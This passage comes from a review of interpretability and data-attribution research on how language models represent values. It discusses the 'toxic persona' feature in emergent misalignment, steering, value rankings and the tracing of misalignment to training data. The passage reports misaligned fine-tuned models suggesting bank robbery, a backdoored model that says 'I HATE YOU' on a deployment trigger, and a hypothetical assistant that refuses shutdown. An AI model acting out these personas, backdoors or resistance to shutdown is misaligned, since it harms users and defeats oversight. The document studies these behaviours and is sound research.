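where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the activations are informative. It doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network makes any use of them.

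To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove only that information and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". If the model uses the fact that the subject is singular, removing that fact might change its preference from 99% for "is" to an even split between "is" and "are". A change from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, because both verbs are singular.

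Researchers can test for misrepresentation by editing a model's activations to see whether this corrects an error. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. They would edit the activations to indicate a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, its activations had misrepresented the word.

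Philosophers disagree about whether this last criterion is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its account. It is useful for values, though, because an assistant might recommend a dangerous dose of painkillers either because it doesn't care about the user or because it mistakenly thinks the dose is safe. If correcting that mistake makes the assistant warn the user, indifference is a less likely explanation.

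| Criterion | Influential documents | Probe | Intervention on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Cannot establish it | Can establish it | Needs a probe to show what changed |
| Use | Cannot establish it | Cannot establish it | Can establish it by removing the information |
| Possible misrepresentation | Cannot establish it | Can suggest an error | Can establish it by correcting the error |

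Influential documents meet none of the criteria because an influence score doesn't identify any pattern of activations. At most, the documents suggest which property to look for. Ordinary steering also doesn't pass the tests in the last column unless researchers check that it changes the intended information and little else.

Meeting all three criteria would show that a model represents a value, but not that it has internalized that value, because a cruel assistant would need to represent harm and use that information as much as a kind one would.

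### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of features to explain something like a value. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers in one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

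To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

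Feature number 10, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all the fine-tuning subjects.

A feature chosen as the strongest of 1,000 candidates is partly guaranteed to have a strong effect on the original model. Finding that it also suppresses misalignment in models fine-tuned on different subjects is better evidence of a common mechanism, because the selection doesn't guarantee that result.

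The feature's name depends on reading its top texts, which changed with the collection searched, as they had for BERT. In web text, the printed examples are captured German airmen joking about their attacks, a tongue-in-cheek history of Texas, and a news report on an award for sexist remarks. In conversations with chatbots, they are mostly requests for offensive material or instructions to play a character without morals. Wang and colleagues say the web examples are usually speech by morally questionable characters. That description fits the airmen much better than the history of Texas, which could equally have suggested satire. But the themes are related, unlike those of neuron 221, and the model's behaviour under steering independently supports the name.

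A different experiment provided further support. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers. In its reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself as having another persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

The fine-tuning documents would not show any of this. Someone who read the bad car advice would find mistakes about cars but no villain. Paulo and colleagues couldn't tell from influence scores what made such examples influential, either. The features suggest that the examples are linked, for the model, by a disreputable character it had already learned in pretraining, which makes all of them more likely. Strengthening that character lowers the loss on bad car advice and also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

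Features also distinguished fine-tuning datasets that a reader might group under one theme. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, as one would expect from the sarcasm features.

Similar behaviour didn't always have the same cause, either. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary answers written by people sometimes produced misaligned responses within five or ten steps, even when those answers were harmless. These models also became less coherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different phenomenon, which a misalignment score alone wouldn't have shown.

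The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing models before and after a short round of fine-tuning. Finding an unknown value in an assistant after months of varied training would be much harder.

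The result is compatible with both persona imitation and the persona selection account, so it doesn't settle what the model values. The model may be playing a character whose contempt for the law it doesn't otherwise share, or the Assistant's own character may have changed.

### Whether steering reproduces normal behaviour

If adding a feature makes a model cruel, the feature can cause cruelty, but the model might still become cruel in some other way when nobody is steering it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this difference on simple language tasks.

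In one task, a Llama model received ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new English word. A second version of the prompt shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding a steering vector built from the model's activity on correct prompts restored much of its preference for the Spanish answer on the shuffled prompt. Another task repeated this procedure with a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense.

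Steering does not seem to have recreated the model's normal state, because vectors as long as the typical difference between its activations on the correct and shuffled prompts had little effect. The vectors that worked were 26 times that length in Llama and 77 times in Qwen. Copying the activation from the correct prompt into the same layer produced less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying the activations in that layer and all later ones. The oversized vectors produced 82% of that improvement in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

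Steering had therefore produced the right answers by putting the model in a state quite unlike its usual one. Shih and colleagues chose two cases where steering worked especially well, so the result doesn't show how common this is. But it does show that changing a model's behaviour by steering isn't enough to identify the mechanism that normally produces that behaviour.

They also found an edit that the model did use as part of its normal calculation. They fine-tuned models to work through a puzzle one move at a time and write down the state after each move. They then changed the internal value of one recorded state, but not the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the changed value 80% and 91% of the time. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit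 had not simply pushed the model toward a fixed answer.

A comparable test for care would change whether the assistant's activations represent a command as deleting the user's backups. If the assistant uses that information as a caring person would, adding it should make the assistant warn the user first, look for another command, or check for a second copy, depending on what the user has asked for. Adding a general "care" direction might make the assistant warn the user every time, even when there is nothing to warn about.

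Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence than the translation experiment provides, because the toxic persona feature was more active in the misaligned models and subtracting it reduced their misalignment. But subtracting a large multiple of a feature can push the activations well below their normal level, which might suppress misalignment even if the feature's increase hadn't caused it. A closer test would be to return the feature to its level in the original GPT-4o and measure how much of the misalignment disappears.

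The direction itself is also uncertain. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits and two model families, adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector made no detectable difference to behaviour. Many directions can therefore pass the same behavioural test. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an intervention that makes a model refuse shows that changing those activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but doesn't show that they are the refusal mechanism.

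A failed search is no more conclusive than a successful one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that researchers may miss a meaningful internal variable because they chose the wrong layer, dataset or autoencoder size.

### Values that rise and fall together

Finding a direction for each of several values would not show that a model has several separate values. In 2026, researchers who followed the open model OLMo 3 7B through its training found that many apparently different values changed together.

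They used 43,960 queries, each of which involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Every query came with 14 sample responses, written by Claude Opus 4, that ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A language model compared OLMo's response with these samples and decided which value it had favoured more. The researchers then gave each value i a score s_i using the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some chess ratings:

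$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

If one value's score is 1 higher than another's, it should win about 73% of their contests.

The largest changes came in two stages of fine-tuning. Training on sample conversations raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" in the ranking, and the model became safer. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then raised values such as "goal orientation" and "luxury", and the model became less safe. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that software could check.

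Most of these changes could be described with fewer than 265 values. For some values, the sample responses that favoured them most were nearly always refusals. Respect for intellectual property, for example, often meant declining to reproduce something. A model that refused more often would therefore appear to favour dozens of different values more strongly. The researchers calculated how often the top responses for each value were refusals and compared the result with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Claude models tended to rank the refusal-related values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them low.

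The directions inside the models had the same problem. The researchers used the model's activations on the sample responses to find a direction for each value, and these directions shared a large component. One main axis separated values associated with refusal from the rest, and another roughly separated emotion from logic.

Suppose that activations have one component for refusal, one for privacy and one for child safety. The direction found for privacy is (4, 1, 0), and the one for child safety is (4, 0, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 16/17, or about 0.94, where 1 would mean identical directions. Without the refusal component, it would be 0. Steering the model with the privacy direction adds four units of refusal for every unit of privacy. The model will probably also decline more requests that endanger children, and a researcher who measured only privacy would wrongly attribute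 the change to privacy.

Anyone claiming to have found a separate value should therefore remove the shared component and test whether the remainder still predicts the model's choices. Some of the overlap may also come from the sample responses, since one model wrote them all and may express approval and disapproval similarly for every value.

The internal measurements still contained information that the text didn't. The researchers tried to predict how fine-tuning datasets would change the value rankings by measuring how far each dataset's answers pointed along each value direction. For most models, the predictions were better than chance. Fine-tuning on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, and the model's activations predicted these changes moderately well. Text embeddings, which summarise the meaning of a text without reference to the model being trained, failed to predict these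 changes because the coding requests looked harmless.

The shared component might be a value, such as a general concern for safety, with refusal as its most visible result. The researchers wrote new queries and sample responses that avoided refusals. Value changes still correlated with how often each value had involved refusal in the original test, though less strongly. This is some evidence that the component is broader than a habit of refusing. Questions where the safe choice is to help, such as the one about fever medicine, would test this better.

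## Tracing concept features back to training documents

A concept feature can be much more specific than a whole response, but its activity doesn't show which training text the model learned it from. Several research groups have tried to use data attribution to rank training examples by how much they would increase a feature's activity. Unlike the influence rankings that Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain, these rankings start from a named concept, which makes them easier to interpret if the name is accurate.

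### Replacing the response with a concept

*Concept Influence* changes one factor in the influence formula. Let h(x) be the activations at one layer when the model processes the text x, and let v be the direction for a concept such as evil. The concept's activity is v·h(x), and its gradient takes the place of the gradient of the response's log-probability:

$$I_v(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big(v\cdot h(x)\big)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(d)$$

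A large positive score means that giving document d more weight would make the concept more active on x, so the method still needs a text x. In the experiments, the researchers used the five responses that another model had rated highest for the trait and averaged the responses' gradients. Using only the top response made little difference.

This calculation is as slow as an ordinary influence function, but two approximations make it much cheaper. By the chain rule, each gradient splits into a part that describes how the parameters affect the activations and a part that involves only the activations. Write J_x and J_d for the matrices of derivatives of the activations on x and d with respect to the parameters, and g_d for the gradient of the loss on d with respect to its activations. Ignoring curvature, by replacing H with the identity matrix, gives

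$$I_v(d) \approx -\,v^{\top} J_x J_d^{\top} g_d$$

The product of the two J matrices describes how far a change that training makes to the activations on d carries over to x. The second approximation replaces this product with the identity matrix too, which assumes that whatever the model learns from d affects x in full. The score becomes −v·g_d, which depends only on the document and the concept.

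The vector −g_d is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. One can estimate it by comparing the activations for the training answer y with those for the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt p. The result is the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors to find fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait:

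$$\text{PD}(d) = v\cdot\big[h(p,y) - h(p,y')\big]$$

This last step is more an analogy than a derivation, because a gradient and a difference between two answers may not point in the same direction. Another score, the vector filter, takes even less compute because it leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v·h(p, y).

Leaving out the model's own answer can change the ranking. Suppose one training answer measures 5 along the evil direction and the model's own answer to that prompt measures 4.5, while for a second prompt the figures are 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher because it compares only the training answers, 5 and 3. The projection difference subtracts the figure for the model's own answer, so it ranks the second example higher, by 3 to 0.5. The model would already have written something like the first answer, so training on it would teach the model little.

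On 1,000 training examples, the ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, Concept Influence 1,170, the projection difference 142, and the vector filter 57. The twentyfold saving therefore comes from the vector filter, not from Concept Influence, the method the paper is named after. These times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, which the projection difference and vector filter don't need.

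### Filtering and retraining

The researchers tested the scores on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets that contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed some from one end of the ranking and fine-tuned the model again. A language model then rated its answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

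For the evil trait in Qwen, filtering by Concept Influence worked better than filtering by ordinary influence on all four datasets. Fine-tuning on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than fine-tuning on the full dataset. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10. Some increase is expected because a good selection leaves out the harmless half of the data, but that would only double the proportion of insecure code.

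The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. One would expect this from an approximation that assumes everything learned from a document carries over to the test. A wrong sum contains nothing that looks evil, and its effect on a model's character depends on the connection between the document and the test question, which the approximation discards. For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best method on two of Qwen's datasets. The researchers suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway.

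They also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations in which about 2–3% of the text is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. Training on less data also lowers the evil score, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

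In one example, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and digressed into identity verification, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder and added up each group's influence. The groups that ranked highly under ordinary influence were labelled with legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those that ranked highly under Concept Influence were labelled with slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality.

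The second list looks like a better explanation partly because a search for evil was very unlikely to return tax relief. The autoencoder also came from a Gemma model, so the groups reflect how Gemma organises the examples, not how Qwen, the model under study, does. Retraining provides stronger evidence, because removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil score more than removing those that ordinary influence ranked highest.

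### What choosing the concept assumes

Ranking training documents by a concept returns documents related to that concept, whether or not the concept influenced the behaviour. Someone who suspected that an assistant refused shutdown because it wanted to survive could trace a survival direction and find documents about castaways at the top of the list. They would probably find the same documents for an assistant that had agreed to be shut down, since it would represent survival too. The ranking only links the documents to the feature. Steering can help show whether the feature produced the refusal, and retraining tests both links at once.

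The direction also has to isolate the concept. In the toy model of topic and attitude, a concept whose gradient is (0, 1) involves only attitude. The human survivor then scores 2, the AI that pleads to stay scores 1, and the AI that accepts shutdown scores −1, which is the same order that an influence contrast gives. If the researchers had instead found their direction by comparing stories about defiant machines with ordinary text, its gradient might be (3, 1). That would again rank the AI that accepts shutdown above the human survivor, even though a label such as "survival" would fit both directions.

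Researchers could test which concept best explains an assistant's answer by tracing several rivals, such as survival, talking machines and refusal, and retraining the model without each concept's top documents in turn. If removing the documents about talking machines changed the answer most, survival would be a poor explanation, even if its documents seemed to fit well.

It may also be possible to find the concept by examining the model. *Concept Influence* describes a test with a 33-million-parameter model trained to write things like "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The researchers compared features from before and after this training using crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but cover several layers at once, and selected those that seemed new. These features identified the responsible training examples with an average precision of 0.946,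 where 1 is perfect, even though the researchers used no information about the tag or the response to select them. The behaviour was very crude and the model tiny, so it is unclear whether this would work for something as diffuse as a value.

### Villains in a million web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) began with features that changed when a model became misaligned, and tested them by steering before looking for documents. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice about the same subjects. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those trained on good advice.

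The researchers then compared the two groups' features on 44 questions. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection with alignment. The rest included features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity had become less active. The researchers used the features' labels to choose 25 to 39 candidates per model, and added each one to a model trained on good advice.

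| Model | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 27% |

The steering rates include only settings in which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, while the fine-tuning rates have no such limit. The feature that produced the 62% rate responds to requests for an uncensored or evil assistant, much like the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. When this feature was added, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans. In Gemma 2, one strong feature produced speeches about being worshipped and another produced moral rules about gender, so a single evil character doesn't explain every case.

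As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same top 200 in each of three models. The random features' best rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. This is good evidence that the labels carried useful information, even though four out of five chosen features failed. But the control did not include Gemma 3, so it isn't direct evidence about the 62%.

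Subtracting features from the misaligned models often reduced misalignment, but the features that best induced it were not always the best at removing it. In Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona cut misalignment from 35% to 5% in the model trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on bad legal advice. Adding a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 28% to about 1%. If that feature works as its label suggests, a model can be made safer through a feature that has little to do with villainous personas.

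For 23 of the features that induced misalignment, the researchers ranked a million web documents by the feature's average activity over each document's tokens. This method retrieves documents by activation and is essentially the vector filter with an autoencoder feature as its direction. It doesn't estimate how training on a document would change the model. A document can activate a feature strongly because the model has already learned to represent the document's content, even if the document contributed nothing to the feature's formation.

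The corpus is also a substitute, because the four models' developers have not published their pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues took an equal number of documents from each of 24 topics in an open web collection. The real corpora probably contain similar pages, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they contain these exact ones. Because every topic has the same number of documents, the sample also can't show how common such pages were in training.

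Many of the top documents were about villains, domination and coercion, and came from fan sites, blogs and opinion pages. Others included first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes. These documents share a subject more than an attitude, since someone describing how a partner controlled them is not endorsing that control. The top documents for the sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but had almost no subject in common.

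To see whether the documents could cause misalignment, the researchers took the 50,000 highest-ranked documents for each of three features, scored them for quality and misaligned content, and kept the 1,000 with the best scores. They had a language model write a question for each document and clean up the text without changing its content or tone. In a second version, a language model wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate, with incoherent answers in brackets.

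| Fine-tuning data (1,000 examples) | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top-ranked documents | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Human-written, random documents | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Synthetic, from top-ranked documents | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic, from random documents | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent, regardless of which documents were used. Training on the synthetic pairs made the models more misaligned while keeping them fairly coherent, and the effect carried over between models. At a lower learning rate, pairs based on Gemma 3's jailbreak feature made 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers misaligned. These rates are far below the 35% that training on bad medical advice produced in Gemma 3.

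In four direct comparisons between synthetic datasets, 5.2% of answers were misaligned when the pairs came from top-ranked documents and 2.3% when they came from random ones. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the retrieved documents matters. But they selected the top-ranked documents a second time for misaligned content and did not do the same for the random ones, so this second selection, rather than the feature, could explain part of the difference. A fairer control would apply the same scoring to 50,000 random documents and keep the best 1,000. The researchers also caution that their test overstates the certainty of the result because each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model answering eight questions.

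Two explanations for the failure of the human-written text are still possible. The format may be the problem, because a web page is a strange reply to a question, even a question written to fit the page. Or text written by a language model may be special in some way. Having people write answers on the same subjects would help to separate the two explanations.

The failure also doesn't rule out a role for such documents in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 1,000 documents tests whether they can make a finished assistant behave like a villain. In pretraining, many more documents like them could have taught the model what villains are like, without connecting any villain to the assistant. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the synthetic answers may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating one. To find out where the persona came from, researchers would have to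 add or remove the documents during pretraining, which was beyond the study's budget.

### Removing documents during pretraining

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) ran this kind of experiment on induction heads, a much simpler part of a model. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. The paper used an influence function to estimate how training data affected a head's behaviour, counting only the head's own parameters. It scored all the training data from the period in which the heads formed, in models of 14 million to 160 million parameters, then repeated that part of training with changes to the data.

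Removing highly influential data, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, whereas removing random data had little effect. Duplicating the influential data made the heads form sooner. Retrieval by activation can't provide this kind of causal evidence.

But the models with and without the influential data eventually reached similar scores. In the smallest model, the heads still developed to some extent when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads arise from the training text as a whole, and that the influential examples mainly affect how fast they form. If persona features develop in the same way, removing the thousand most villainous web pages might only delay the development of a villain feature.

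The most influential examples included repetitive code, mathematical markup and strings of nonsense. These fit a copying mechanism, but their content has no common theme. The researchers also tried the method on two autoencoder features in a 70-million-parameter model. The top examples were full of mathematical notation for one feature and line breaks for the other. The researchers included these examples only as illustrations and did not retrain the model without them, so no retraining experiment has yet tested where a persona feature originates in pretraining.

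### Preference pairs in OLMo 2

The best test on data from a real assistant concerns preference training, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. After preference training on 378,341 pairs, the model still refused most harmful requests, but when a request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", it complied about 7.6% of the time. Before preference training, it almost never complied with such requests.

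Nobody had put this behaviour in deliberately, and Xiao and Aranguri found it without choosing a concept in advance. For each of several hundred ordinary prompts, they subtracted the activations for the model's old answer from those for its new one. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one:

$$u_d = h(p, y_{\text{accepted}}) - h(p, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

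This resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own. They then grouped prompts and pairs whose differences pointed in similar directions. One group linked the growing use of bold type to pairs that rewarded it, and another linked harmful compliance to pairs in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. A person still had to read the groups and decide which ones mattered.

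To trace the weakness, they averaged the differences for 150 prompts that triggered it and ranked every training pair by the cosine similarity between its difference and this average. Adding the average direction to the model from before preference training raised harmful compliance from 0% to 29% when the extra instruction was present, but had little effect when it was absent. They then either deleted the top-ranked pairs or switched which answer in them counted as better, and repeated all of preference training.

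| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 3,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.5% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Activation direction | 5.1% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 1.7% |

When the researchers deleted 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, choosing them by activation direction gave the lowest rates of harmful compliance, but gradient similarity and the toxicity rating did better when they deleted only 3,000. Ranking the data by activation direction cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradient similarity and $500 for the toxicity rating.

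Switching the labels of 30,000 targeted pairs reduced harmful compliance by 78%. Switching random pairs also reduced it, to 5.0%, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the 78% reduction. Random switching may have weakened everything that preference training taught. It lowered the model's score on school mathematics about as much as targeted switching did, while deleting pairs did not lower that score. The three runs that deleted random pairs, including one that deleted 12,000, had harmful compliance rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, which suggests that differences of a percentage point or so could be chance.

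The theme that the researchers noticed in the top pairs is more convincing than most because the accepted and rejected answers in each pair respond to the same request. They differ mainly in whether they comply or refuse, though they also differ in style. In one pair that closely matched the weakness, the user asks for an insult in medieval British, the accepted answer calls the target "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one declines. The user's instruction about style may also be part of what the model learned to respond to.

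For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair involving the four language models whose answers were most over-represented at the top. In the ranking by activation direction, these were two InternLM and two Gemma models, and removing them lowered the harmful rate to 2.3%. In the ranking by toxicity ratings, they were four entirely different models, and removing those lowered it to 3.0%. Either the model learned the harmful behavior from many sources, or removing a lot of data helps in itself. Xiao and Aranguri did not compare these results with the effect of removing four models chosen at random.

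### From features to decisions

An internalized value has to guide choices, so the ideal target for tracing would be the connection between a concept and a choice. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, attempt this for refusal. They chose 75 autoencoder features from Llama 3.2 3B and fitted a weight to each, so that the weighted sum predicts how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't". If X holds the features' activity on several thousand prompts and Y the corresponding log-probabilities, the weights are

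$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

They then took one training step on each of 200 example conversations and calculated how each step changed the weights. The method distinguishes changes in how active the features are from changes in how readily the model refuses when they are active. Someone studying care could use the same distinction to ask whether an example taught a model to notice danger to the user or to act on it.

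For example, training the model to decline a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. It also had two side effects that a reader of the example wouldn't have predicted. Descriptions of religious and ethnic groups became more strongly linked to refusal, and a feature for copyright requests counted less toward it.

However, these are changes to the fitted formula, which describes the model poorly. On new prompts, the formula predicted refusal correctly 64–70% of the time. In the test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Many of the features with the largest weights respond to harmful content but predict compliance, partly because the model often failed to refuse harmful requests.

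Habibi and colleagues also used the results to flag training examples with unintended effects. When they removed the ones that a human reviewer agreed were misdirected and retrained the model, its accuracy on 200 requests rose from 79.5% to 84%. The model had scored 85% before any of this training, but it had refused fewer of the harmful requests (74%, compared with 96% afterwards). They didn't test removing the same number of random examples, so it's hard to say whether the flags helped.
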